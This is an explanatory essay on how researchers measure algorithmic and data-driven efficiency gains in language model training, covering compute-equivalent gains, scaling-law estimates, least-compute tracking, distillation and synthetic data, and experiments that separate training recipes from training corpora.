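# Algorithmic and data progress in language models when better models write the training data

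## Compute, algorithms and data as sources of progress

Developers train a language model by adjusting its internal numbers until it predicts text well. Models improve from year to year because developers use more computation for training, find better training methods, and train on better text. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) named the same three sources of progress (compute, algorithms and data) and remarked that algorithms had traditionally been the hardest to measure. Several groups have since tried, usually by estimating how much less computation is needed each year to reach a given ability. But better training text, some of which other models now write, also reduces the computation needed.

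Suppose a lab's best model writes a large set of worked answers, and the lab trains a small model on them. The small model then performs as well as one trained with ten times the compute. Did the improvement come from a better algorithm or better data?

In 2023, Orca's developers trained the 13-billion-parameter model further on detailed explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated that this extra training cost about 2.5% as much as Orca's original training. Orca then roughly matched ChatGPT, which they estimated had taken about ten times as much compute (a midpoint, with bounds of 4 and 24). The training step was ordinary imitation of example text, which suggests that the gain came from the data. But the idea of asking the larger models for their reasoning as well as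 their answers looks more like an improvement in method. The gain also depended on the larger models already existing.

### What training is, and what it costs

The internal numbers are the model's parameters, and a large model has billions of them. Text reaches the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the loss measures how badly those probabilities fit the actual next token. For each batch of text, training computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to each parameter would move the loss. An optimizer then adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss.

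Developers train language models in stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole sequence for an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. In pretraining, the longest stage, the 32-billion-parameter model trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, largely from crawled sources. Midtraining used another 100 billion tokens, chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering, and a short further stage taught the model to handle long documents. In post-training, the last stage, the model imitated example answers, learned from pairs of better and worse answers, and practised on problems, many with checkable solutions. Everything up to post-training took about 47 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100 chips, and post-training took about 9. Post-training matters more than its short duration suggests. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026),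 improvements in capability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training.

For the compute bill, one rule of thumb does most of the work:

C ≈ 6ND

In the formula C ≈ 6ND, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and C is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP). *CWM* (2025), the technical report on a coding model, explains the 6 by counting operations. To process one token, the model uses each parameter for one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations. The backward pass, which finds the gradients, takes about 4 more, because each layer needs gradients for both its weights and its inputs. For the larger Olmo 3 model, the formula gives 6 × 32 billion × 5.5 trillion, or about 1.06 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

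The rule, set out in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020), omits the part of the compute that grows with context length, the amount of text the model processes at once. That part stays small as long as the model's internal width is well above a twelfth of the context length, so the rule underestimates the compute needed to train on very long documents.

Some newer designs, called mixtures of experts, use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token, so N must count only the active ones. *ÜberWeb* (2026) lists Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. Training it on 17 trillion tokens comes to 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, not far above the figure for Olmo 3. Counting all 400 billion parameters would give a figure about thirty times higher.

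Reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts at a task, requires a different compute estimate. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts roughly 10 operations per parameter per token: 2 for the forward pass that writes the attempts, 2 for the forward pass of a reference copy of the model that scores them, and the usual 6 for the update.

### Putting a better recipe into units of compute

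Benchmark scores make a poor currency for comparing improvements. Five more points on one test may be trivial and on another a breakthrough. Davidson and colleagues therefore translated each improvement into the compute that would have bought the same result, and called the answer the compute-equivalent gain. The procedure goes like this:

1. Train a model with compute C the old way and measure its performance.
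2. Train with the same C and the improvement, and measure again.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that the old way would need to reach the new score.
4. The gain is C′/C.

Suppose an old recipe needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach some score and a new recipe needs 2 × 10²³. The old recipe needs five times as much compute, so the gain is 5.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain. A lab that uses 10²⁴ FLOP with the new recipe has an effective compute of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, measured against the old one. Hernandez and Brown had much the same idea in 2020, when they asked what it would have taken to scale 2012 models up to 2018 abilities with more compute, more parameters, enough extra data to avoid overfitting, some tuning, and "nothing more clever than that".

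The multiplication is valid only if the gain stays at 5 as the budget grows. That figure came from a comparison at one level of performance, so it may not hold at larger budgets.

The gain also depends heavily on the test. Davidson and colleagues estimated a gain of more than 20 on mathematics and factual questions for Toolformer, a small model trained to call a calculator and a search engine. They estimated no gain on translation, even though Toolformer also had a translation tool.

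Training on a stronger model's output is a further problem for the idea. Anson Ho explained why in February 2026, writing for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. If the largest run used 10²⁵ FLOP, copying from that model reduces the compute needed to reproduce its abilities, but does not let the next run of 10²⁵ FLOP go beyond them. Davidson and colleagues had given the same warning about Orca, whose technique needs a better model as teacher and so cannot improve the largest models. The lab in the opening example did get a tenfold gain for its small model, but it would be a mistake to multiply the budget of its next flagship by ten because of that gain.

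### "Algorithmic progress" as whatever compute does not explain

Hernandez and Brown measured how much compute newer model designs needed to classify images as accurately as AlexNet, a model from 2012, when trained on a standard collection called ImageNet. The compute required fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. Because the images stayed the same, the savings had to come from the methods, so Hernandez and Brown could fairly call their result algorithmic.

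Studies of language models have mostly had to rely on published models, each trained on its own text. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) gathered over 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula that predicts loss from the number of parameters, the number of tokens and the date. The date term captured improvement that parameters and tokens could not explain, which they called algorithmic progress. They wrote that their measured savings "pertain to both algorithmic improvements and data quality improvements", which the formula could not separate.

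Suppose a lab retrains its 2021 model in 2023 with the same training code but a better-filtered scrape of the web, and reaches the same loss with half the tokens. N is unchanged, while D and C have halved. The only other input to the formula that has changed is the date, so the formula attributes a twofold gain to algorithmic progress.

The practice of crediting algorithms with all progress that compute doesn't explain is older than language models. Hernandez and Brown described earlier work on chess and Go that estimated how much doubling the hardware raised a program's rating and attributed all other gains to software. More recently, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) regressed the performance of 809 models on compute, release date and developer. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), an account of that work from their own institute, describes the contribution common to all developers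 as shared algorithmic progress. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) repeated Ho and colleagues' eight-month halving time in a section on the "invention or refinement of algorithms", where readers would be unlikely to realize that cleaner text had contributed.

Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), found that "algorithmic progress" covers very different things: changes to the core learning algorithm, techniques that reduce the compute needed for long texts, engineering for particular chips, data improvements, and new kinds of training that can't be measured in terms of efficiency. Chip engineering doesn't belong in this category when progress is measured in FLOP, since it makes operations faster or cheaper without reducing their number.

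Ho now considers "algorithmic progress" something of a misnomer, including in his own earlier use, and instead writes of "software progress", meaning any reduction in the training compute needed to reach a given ability, whether from algorithms or data. The newer term is better because it doesn't assume which of the two produced the gains. "Algorithmic progress" can then refer to the part due to architecture, optimizer and training procedure, and "data progress" to the part due to training data. The experiment in *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) makes nearly the same distinction, between a model recipe (architecture, optimizer, initialization and learning rate schedule) and a corpus (the text, along with the scraping and filtering that produced it).

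### Quantity, quality and coverage

"Better data" covers several things, which enter accounts of progress in different places. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) distinguishes quantity, quality and coverage. Quantity means more of what a lab already has, such as more encyclopedia articles or more coding exercises of the same difficulty. Quality means examples that demonstrate the same skills at a higher standard, either because an expert wrote them or because a filter removed the bad ones. Coverage means knowledge or skills that the data lacked. Forethought's example is the step-by-step building of a financial model in a spreadsheet, where earlier data had shown only finished spreadsheets.

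Data quantity is already counted as compute, because D, the number of training tokens, is one of the factors in 6ND. Doubling the tokens doubles the compute for a given model size, so the resulting improvement is attributed to scale. The formula has no term for the quality or coverage of the data. A token of forum spam and a token of a worked proof each add one to D, so any extra improvement from training on the proof is counted in the remainder.

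Even the quantity of data is not entirely separable from software progress. A lab that runs short of text has to repeat it, and training on a repeated token takes as much compute as training on a new one. Dozens of passes over a heavily filtered corpus give worse results than a larger corpus of lower average quality, according to *pretraining progress is mostly data*. More text can therefore improve the results from each unit of compute, which also looks like software progress.

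Broader coverage in the training data can produce very large gains on tests that draw on the added material. The usual cleaning of scraped text strips out the symbols and formatting that mathematical expressions depend on. Minerva is a version of PaLM, an existing language model, trained further on scientific papers that kept them. On the two hardest benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter Minerva beat the original 540-billion-parameter PaLM, which Davidson and colleagues recorded as a gain of more than 67-fold. On two easier benchmarks, the gain was about fivefold. The data and extra training were the same, so the size of the gain depended on how much of the newly covered material each test required.

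### Data from models, and tasks to practise on

Synthetic data is training text that a model writes or rewrites. The model that writes it is the generator, and the model that trains on it is the student. Producing this data can take a lot of compute. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that generating post-training data for Olmo 3 took about 4.9 million GPU hours. Training the 32-billion-parameter model took about 1.4 million GPU hours in total, on a different chip.

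Distillation trains a student model to imitate a stronger model, the teacher. The student can learn from the teacher's text, as Orca did, or from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token, which carry more information than the chosen token alone.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts tasks and receives a reward when its work passes an automatic check, for example that the answer to a sum is right or that a program runs and gives the correct output. The model learns from its own successful attempts, so nobody needs to supply a worked solution.

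Reinforcement learning (RL) requires an environment, which consists of a set of tasks, a setting in which the model can act and a checker that scores the result. Forethought describes one kind of RL environment in which a model has to rebuild a complex piece of real software.

In practice these sources of progress overlap. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a form of distillation in which the student produces its own attempts, as in reinforcement learning, and uses the same infrastructure. The main difference is that the training signal comes from the teacher's probabilities, so no external reward is needed. Whether to call this a new training procedure or a new source of data is mostly a matter of preference.

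Davidson and colleagues report an early experiment in which researchers trained a small model on a larger model's solutions to coding puzzles. The small model's score rose from 7.5% to 21.5%. When the researchers first ran the solutions through a Python interpreter and kept only the correct ones, the score reached 38.2%. This filtering improved the data, but it was also a step in a procedure that someone had invented. All of the gain is software progress, but how much of it is algorithmic depends on whether the filtering counts as a data improvement or an algorithmic one.

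The distinction between algorithmic and data progress matters to forecasters because the two may not continue at the same rate. Many projections multiply the growth of physical compute by the growth of software efficiency and extrapolate the product. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse do this in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), where effective compute from pretraining alone rises more than tenfold a year. If much of the software growth came from finding and cleaning text that people had already written, the past rate is a poor guide once that text runs low. Models might make up the difference by writing better data than people did or by generating it through practice. Forethought expects this to work but to be harder than extracting skill from human experts, in which case forecasts based on the old trend would predict somewhat faster progress than actually occurs. The distinction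 also matters for competition, because every lab can use a published training method, but expert demonstrations and custom environments help only the companies that own them.

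## How efficiency trends are measured, and where data enters

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that treating software progress as whatever compute can't explain is like the way economists estimate productivity growth, as the growth left over after they account for capital and labour.

Some researchers estimate efficiency gains in language models by fitting a formula that relates performance to model size, data and date. Others pick a score and track the least compute any model has needed to reach it.

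### Adding the date to a scaling law

A scaling law is a formula for how loss falls as models and datasets grow. In their 2024 study, Ho and colleagues started from a widely used one:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss per token, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain even with unlimited model size and data, because text is never fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. The constants A and B set how large these losses are, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

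Ho and colleagues then assumed that parameters and tokens become more useful every year at a constant rate, so that a billion tokens in 2020 do the work of a larger number in 2015. This adds a date factor to each term:

L = E + (A/N^α) · e^(−α_year · t) + (B/D^β) · e^(−β_year · t)

Here t is the number of years between a reference date and the model's publication. The new constants, α_year and β_year, set how quickly the two extra losses fall over time if N and D stay the same. The preferred version omits E, because the data were insufficient to estimate it precisely, and uses separate values of A and B for each test collection.

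The usefulness of a token doubles every (β/β_year) × ln 2 years, and that of a parameter every (α/α_year) × ln 2 years. Because compute is proportional to N × D, the growth rate of compute efficiency is the sum of the growth rates for tokens and parameters.

The models came from about 200 papers, plus 25 models that the team tested. Each had a result on WikiText-103 or WikiText-2, which consist of Wikipedia articles, or on Penn Treebank, which is mostly newspaper text. Of the more than 400 models, about 231 had a known date, size, amount of training data and loss.

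The fit gave 0.040 for β and 0.036 for β_year, so the usefulness of a token doubled about every nine months. The corresponding values for parameters were 0.068 and 0.004, which imply a doubling time of nearly twelve years. Together, these rounded figures imply that the compute requirement halves every 8.7 months. The paper's median estimate is 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to a 2.7-fold gain per year, with an interval of roughly 1.8 to 6.3.

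These numbers are weak evidence that nearly all the progress came from the data side, because the fit could barely separate the two yearly constants. Whenever resampling the models raised one constant, it lowered the other, and neither differed significantly from zero. Ho wrote for Epoch AI in February 2026 that small changes to the fitting procedure could shift most of the gain to parameters. Even a reliable figure for tokens would not show how much of the gain came from better text and how much from better use of the same text.

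The overall rate is also less certain than it first looked. The central estimate in Ho's 2026 essay is still about 3 times a year, but the 95% interval, calculated from updated data, runs from 1.5 to 64. Over five years, the low end compounds to about an 8-fold gain and the high end to about a billion-fold gain.

### Labs choose how much data to use

The formula assumes that all labs in a given year have equally good software. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, pointed out that they don't, and that labs choose how much data to use partly based on how good their methods are. This can bias the estimate in either direction.

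If the labs with the largest datasets also have the best data engineering, a larger D tends to come with cleaner text, and the fit attributes the benefit of the cleaning to size. The estimate of β is then too high, and the estimated rate of progress, which depends on β_year/β, is too low. The errors reverse if labs with better methods collect less data because they can beat their rivals with a modest dataset. Whitfill simulated both cases with the real dataset sizes and dates. With a true growth rate of 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% when data size and hidden quality had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5.

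There is some evidence that the estimate is too high. In experiments that varied the amount of data and kept the method fixed, β was about 0.37, roughly nine times the value Ho and colleagues found. Using 0.37 in their formula without changing β_year cuts the yearly gain in data efficiency from about 2.5-fold to about 1.1-fold. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the two values could differ for many other reasons, but Ho has called it "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Ho and colleagues had already noticed a similar mismatch and thought that the range of their models might explain it. About 80% of the models with known compute lie between 4 × 10¹⁷ and 10²² FLOP, where it is hard to tell the competing scaling laws apart.

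A gain of 10% a year is hard to reconcile with how much better small models have become. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b (2025) used about as much training compute as GPT-3 (2020) but does far better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Ho's essay estimates that improvement at 2 to 5 times a year. But MMLU scores and loss on Wikipedia measure different things, which matters a great deal for data.

### Loss and benchmark scores count different amounts of data progress

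Suppose a lab replaces a fifth of its web text with worked mathematics problems and code, and trains the same model with the same compute. The model might now pass a mathematics test that it would otherwise have failed. Its loss on Wikipedia articles would hardly change, and might rise a little because it has seen less text of that kind. A better optimizer, by contrast, would lower the loss on almost any text.

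Loss on a fixed corpus therefore captures most of an algorithmic improvement, but only the part of a data improvement that helps predict that corpus. The test datasets in the 2024 study reduce the role of data further. WikiText and Penn Treebank come with their own training text, which stayed the same for years, and researchers comparing architectures commonly trained on it. Data progress could enter the estimate only through models such as GPT-3 and Gopher, whose developers assembled their own training data.

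On a benchmark of mathematics problems, the lab with the new data gets full credit. It would also get credit for training on questions that closely resemble the test, even if this made the model no more useful for anything else. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, looked for signs of this. They split benchmarks from 2024 onwards into those that leading labs had publicly reported and those that none had, then estimated each model's ability from each group. Estimated ability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks, on a scale where the best models gain about 0.55 units a year, but a gap of that size could easily have come from chance.

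This is mildly reassuring about training for particular tests, but less so about training for tests in general, because training a model on exam-style questions of every kind would raise its scores in both groups and leave no gap between them.

### Tracking the least compute for a given score

Estimating progress from the least compute needs much less theory. Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, did it as follows:

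1. Choose a score on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a testing company. The index averages ten benchmarks.
2. Go through the models that reach that score in order of release, and keep each one that took less training compute than all those before it.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of their compute against the date. The slope gives the yearly fall in compute.
4. Repeat for other scores and combine the slopes.

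Scher used Epoch AI's compute estimates for models released between March 2023 and September 2025. The compute needed to reach a given score fell by a median of 16-fold a year across scores. An average weighted by Scher's judgement of which slopes to trust gave 57-fold, the basis for the title. Scher's guess for the following year was lower, at 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. Scher saw falling prices for running models as a small reason to guess even lower.

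The individual slopes vary widely. The compute required to reach a score of 50 fell by about half in a year, while the compute required to reach 45 fell by a factor of about 30,000 a year. Grok 3, which took an enormous amount of compute, was the first model in the data to pass 45. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed it about a week later with an estimated tenth of the compute. This tenfold drop occurred because a less efficient lab released its model first, not because anyone made a tenfold discovery that week.

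When Scher removed two very large models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, the weighted average fell from 57 to 44, while the median stayed at 16. The median is the better number, but even it may be too high, because the method keeps only the models that used the least compute. Underestimating a model's compute is likely to create a false record, whereas most overestimates have no effect. An early version of Scher's analysis gave about 200-fold a year because of a couple of faulty entries.

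Still, some of the progress is visible without fitting a trend line. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after the same developer's Qwen2.5-72B and took about a tenth of the compute to train. With its reasoning mode on, it beat the older model. Scher also compared the two before post-training and found them very close, so most of the saving was already present after pretraining.

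Ho and colleagues had tried the same method on loss in an appendix to their 2024 paper. The compute needed to match three older models halved every 15, 6 and 7 months, an efficiency gain of about 2 to 4 times a year, compared with 16 times a year on benchmarks. The periods differ, and benchmark scores also reflect post-training, which the 2024 study left out. But better data is an obvious candidate for part of the gap, since it affects benchmark scores much more than loss on Wikipedia.

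Scher deliberately included distilled models and models trained on synthetic data because the aim was to measure catch-up, which is how soon others can cheaply reach an ability that already exists. It doesn't matter for this measure that a stronger model wrote the training text, because existing models will normally help to train later ones. Frontier progress, by contrast, is how much further the leading lab can get with a given amount of compute. Catch-up could well be faster, and Scher warns against confusing the two.

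Scher's figures also leave out post-training compute, which Scher thinks is below 10% of pretraining compute for the vast majority of the models. They use reasoning models at their highest effort setting, so part of the apparent saving in training compute is offset by the extra compute used each time a model reasons at length.

### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before models get nearly everything right. In the *Rosetta Stone* study, Ho and colleagues got around this by combining 38 benchmarks and 179 models. They gave each model a single capability number and each benchmark a difficulty, and assumed that scores follow an S-shaped curve:

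score = σ(s × (capability − difficulty))

The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1, and s sets how steeply scores rise on that benchmark. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Next they related capability to training compute F:

capability = k × log F + b

The slope k measures how much capability rises with compute when the training methods and data stay the same, and b measures the quality of those methods and data. The estimate of k, 0.168, is the average across three families of LLaMA models, each consisting of models of different sizes trained the same way. With k fixed at this value, b can be calculated for every model. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

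The rise in b is called algorithmic progress, but it includes every change between training recipes, including changes in the data. The models within each family train on the same text, so b includes all of the data progress and k includes none.

The result depends heavily on k, because the less progress is attributed to extra compute, the more is attributed to better recipes. Using the LLaMA 2 family alone gives an efficiency gain of 4-fold a year, while using LLaMA 3.1 alone gives 20-fold. Across the three families, the confidence intervals run from 1-fold to 50-fold. An ordinary regression on compute and date gives 20-fold (7 to 40), and the least-compute method gives estimates from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold.

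The main analysis excludes distilled models. Including them changes the estimate only from about 6 to about 5, but distillation probably matters more than this small change suggests. The main estimate follows the most capable models, and distilled models are mostly smaller, cheaper versions of them. Labs also often don't disclose distillation, and Ho and colleagues thought that OpenAI's o3, a leading model, might have learned partly from GPT-4.5. They could not screen out synthetic data at all. Many recent models probably trained on some, but outsiders don't know how much, and there is no obvious threshold for excluding a model. Both estimates therefore include an unknown contribution from text that models wrote.

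Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, measured ability by time horizon, the length of the software tasks (in human working time) that an AI agent completes half the time. They assumed that the horizon depends on effective compute and follows a power law:

log Y = constant + γ × (log A + log C)

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute and A is the multiplier that converts training compute into effective compute. Within a family of models A stays the same, so the growth of Y with C gives γ. Dividing the growth in log Y over time by γ gives the growth in effective compute, and subtracting the growth in actual compute leaves the growth in A. The resulting estimate was that A grows about 3.5-fold a year. Ho's 2026 essay lists the estimate as 3-fold, with a 95% interval of 2 to 40.

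The *Rosetta Stone* study used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families because distillation and data quality vary little within each. But it could use Qwen 2.5 only after readmitting models labelled as distilled, which shows how uncertain those labels are. Consistency within a family also helps only to estimate γ. Better data in later models, including synthetic data, still counts towards A.

In the essay for Epoch AI, Ho's best guess is that efficiency improves about 10-fold a year after counting all training compute, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, guessed about 4-fold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

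| Estimate | Yardstick | Gain per year | Interval | Distilled models and synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Loss on Wikipedia and newspaper text | about 3× | 1.5× to 64× (95%, updated) | No separate treatment |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon | 3.5× | 2× to 40× (95%, as Ho lists it) | Minimal within the families used for the slope; no correction to the trend |
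| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 38 benchmarks on one scale | about 6× | 1× to 50× (across families) | Distilled models out, then in (5×); synthetic data in |
| Scher | Average of ten benchmarks | 16× (median); overall guess 20× | 2× to 200× (80%, for the guess) | Both in, on purpose |
| Ho's guess for Epoch AI | Judgement from all the evidence | 10× | 2× to 50× (80%) | Data gains count as software progress |

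*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (February 2026), a regression of 809 models by Mertens and colleagues, shows that the least compute needed for a given score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, has fallen rapidly. But the training compute of the top models rose nearly 5,000-fold over the same period, far more than the estimated contribution of better software. So software mattered most for small, efficient models, while the top models improved mainly through more compute.

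Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 7,000 model versions from 2022 to 2026. For each of six benchmarks, they drew a line near the top of the scores that models reach at each level of pretraining compute. On four of the six, a line fitted to earlier models still held for later ones, and the share of models below it was off by less than 2%. The line kept moving up only in mathematical reasoning.

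That result fits poorly with a general gain of 10-fold a year. The two can partly be reconciled, because a line near the top can stay in place while a few exceptional models rise above it, and the least-compute method uses only exceptional models. Even so, the result casts doubt on whether the fastest estimates apply to every kind of task. Mathematics is also a subject where labs can easily produce and check new training data.

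### Efficiency gains that grow with compute

A different explanation for the fast trend has little to do with data. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) asked which inventions could account for the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study implies over about a decade. They retrained small models with individual improvements removed and found that most of the improvements were each worth less than a factor of 2. Multiplying the separate gains over an older design predicts a 21.7-fold gain, but combining the improvements in one model produced only a 7.9-fold gain, so the improvements partly overlap.

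They then tested whether the gains depend on scale by comparing the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory. They trained each at a range of sizes on the same web text. The part of the loss above a floor of 1.9 fell with compute, C, as C^−0.093 for the transformer and C^−0.067 for the LSTM. With these exponents, each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute makes its efficiency gain over the LSTM about 2.4 times larger. In the experiments, the gain rose from 7.9-fold at a high loss to 29-fold at a lower one.

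In the revised version of the paper, Gundlach and colleagues extended these lines to about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the compute of a notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching from the LSTM to an early transformer improves efficiency 352-fold. Another 3.7-fold gain comes from what they call Chinchilla rebalancing, which followed the discovery that labs had been training models that were too large on too little text. Everything else they counted contributes 2.6-fold, for a total gain of 3,360-fold. Because the gains multiply, they compare them on a logarithmic scale, where the two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total.

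An earlier version of this work gave a total of 6,930-fold, and Ho's 2026 essay mentions more than 20,000-fold at 10²³ FLOP. The revised total is very uncertain, partly because it is extrapolated over several orders of magnitude from models with at most 29 million parameters. Reducing or increasing the gap between the exponents by a quarter changes the total to 485-fold or 35,860-fold, respectively. Better tuning of the LSTM might shrink the gap.

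If the explanation is right, the trend is weaker evidence of invention than it seems. A lab could adopt the transformer, invent nothing more, and still show rising efficiency every year by training larger models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes how researchers then mistake the growing advantage of one old invention for a steady supply of new ones.

The measured rate also depends on the recipe used for comparison. Suppose a lab trains a mixture-of-experts transformer every year, with more compute each time and no other changes. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its efficiency gain over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year. Its gain over an ordinary transformer stays at 2-fold, so the growth rate is zero. Both figures are correct, so a claim such as "software improves 3-fold a year" is incomplete without a reference recipe and a level of compute.

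Scale dependence explains the 2012 to 2023 trend much better than it explains recent progress. The transformer dates from 2017 and Chinchilla rebalancing from 2022, so neither can account for much of the fall in compute that Scher found between 2023 and 2025. The record-setting models in that analysis also used less and less compute, and scale-dependent methods help least at low compute. Ho similarly notes that capabilities improved over the year before the essay without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily.

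The paper also doesn't put an upper limit on the contribution of data. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments with different datasets. From other research they estimated a gain of at most 3-fold from better data, but they judged the figure too uncertain to include in their total of 3,360. The 6.5-fold gap between that total and 22,000 isn't an upper limit either, because both totals could be wrong by far more than 6.5-fold, and both are based on loss, where much of the benefit of better data doesn't show up. Measuring that benefit takes experiments that change the text and the training method separately.

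## Experiments that change the data and the training method separately

Published models usually differ in both data and training method, so even large gaps between them are hard to explain. A commenter on Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* pointed out that Gopher, a 2021 DeepMind model family, does as well on HellaSwag as two open families from 2023, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, with roughly a tenth of the compute. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the most sensible ending for a short passage. The commenter found no algorithm in the Gopher paper that obviously accounted for the gap. Byrnes replied that Gopher's developers had about twenty times as much book text, which might explain it.

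A grid of training runs can separate the two explanations. The smallest useful grid has four runs with equal compute, one for each pairing of the old or new recipe with the old or new corpus. Comparing runs that share a recipe gives the effect of the data, and comparing runs that share a corpus gives the effect of the recipe. The run with both the new recipe and the new corpus shows whether each improvement helps as much in combination as it does alone.

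### Seven recipes and seven corpora

Patel and Han (2026) built a much larger grid for *pretraining progress is mostly data*, an essay published by the Dwarkesh Podcast. They chose one openly published model recipe and one public corpus for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, and differ in many details, such as how the model represents word order. The oldest corpus, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, was filtered from far larger web scrapes using much more sophisticated methods.

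The measurement worked like this:

1. Take one of five compute budgets between 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁹ FLOP.
2. Train models of several sizes with that budget, and use the loss on held-out text from the same corpus to find the best size.
3. Score the result on OLMES, which combines ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.
4. Repeat with at least three random seeds, and plot the score against compute.
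5. Find the least compute with which a newer recipe or corpus reaches the score of the older one, and calculate the compute-equivalent gain.

Loss on a fixed text would have been less noisy than OLMES, but it would have favoured whichever corpus most resembled that text. Every run used GPT-2's tokenizer and a context of 2,048 tokens, so the results leave out progress in tokenizers and in handling long documents. Patel and Han searched for a good learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. For OLMo-2 they used the rate its developers recommend.

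At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data had the same effect as using 12.0 times as much compute, and six years of better training recipes had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. The yearly gains were 1.51-fold for data (1.45 to 1.57) and 1.24-fold for recipes (1.19 to 1.29), where the ranges cover one standard deviation. Changing both together gave a 1.57-fold gain per year (1.49 to 1.65).

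### Why the two gains do not multiply

The joint gain of 1.57-fold a year compounds to about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the separate gains, 12.0 and 3.7, gives about 44-fold, so the combination saves only about a third as much compute as would be expected from the separate gains. Noise probably doesn't explain all of the gap, since even the top of the range for the joint rate compounds to only about 20-fold.

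This is surprising, because Patel and Han also concluded that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and fitted a simple formula:

score = average + recipe effect + corpus effect

The formula explains 88% of the variance in the scores. If recipes had worked well only with particular corpora, it would have fitted much worse.

The two results can both be right because the formula compares scores at one fixed budget, while the joint gain compares budgets at one fixed score. To match what the 2019 pair achieves with 10¹⁹ FLOP, the 2025 pair needs only about 7 × 10¹⁷, and an improvement may raise the score less in such a small run. Suppose that at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOP the new corpus adds 8 points, the new recipe adds 3, and the two together add 11, so their effects are additive. If the recipe adds only 1 point at the smaller budget,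 the joint gain will be smaller than the product of the separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues found that some gains do depend on scale in this way, but the published grid of scores covers only one budget, so it can't confirm that this explains the difference.

The good fit also doesn't rule out a real interaction. The remaining 12% of the variance includes both interactions and noise, which can't be separated because each combination in the grid had only one seed. The joint gain depends on a single combination, the newest recipe on the newest corpus, and a formula can fit the other 48 combinations well and still be wrong about that one.

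### What the twelvefold gain measures

At the common ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ FLOP is enough to train a model of roughly 290 million parameters on 6 billion tokens. Even OpenWebText has more tokens than that, so the models probably never had to repeat text. The twelvefold gain therefore probably came from better text, with little or no contribution from having more of it.

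It isn't clear whether the gain from data would be larger or smaller for a frontier model. A large training run would have to repeat OpenWebText many times, which favours the newer corpora. But Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters most for small models, which have little capacity to waste on bad text.

The gain from recipes is more likely to be an underestimate. Patel and Han think that model research mainly helped by making very large training runs possible, because it prevented unstable gradients and got around limits on memory and communication between chips. Those problems hardly arise at 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train the larger Olmo 3 model. This may partly explain why the joint rate of 1.57 is so far below Ho and colleagues' central estimate of 3.

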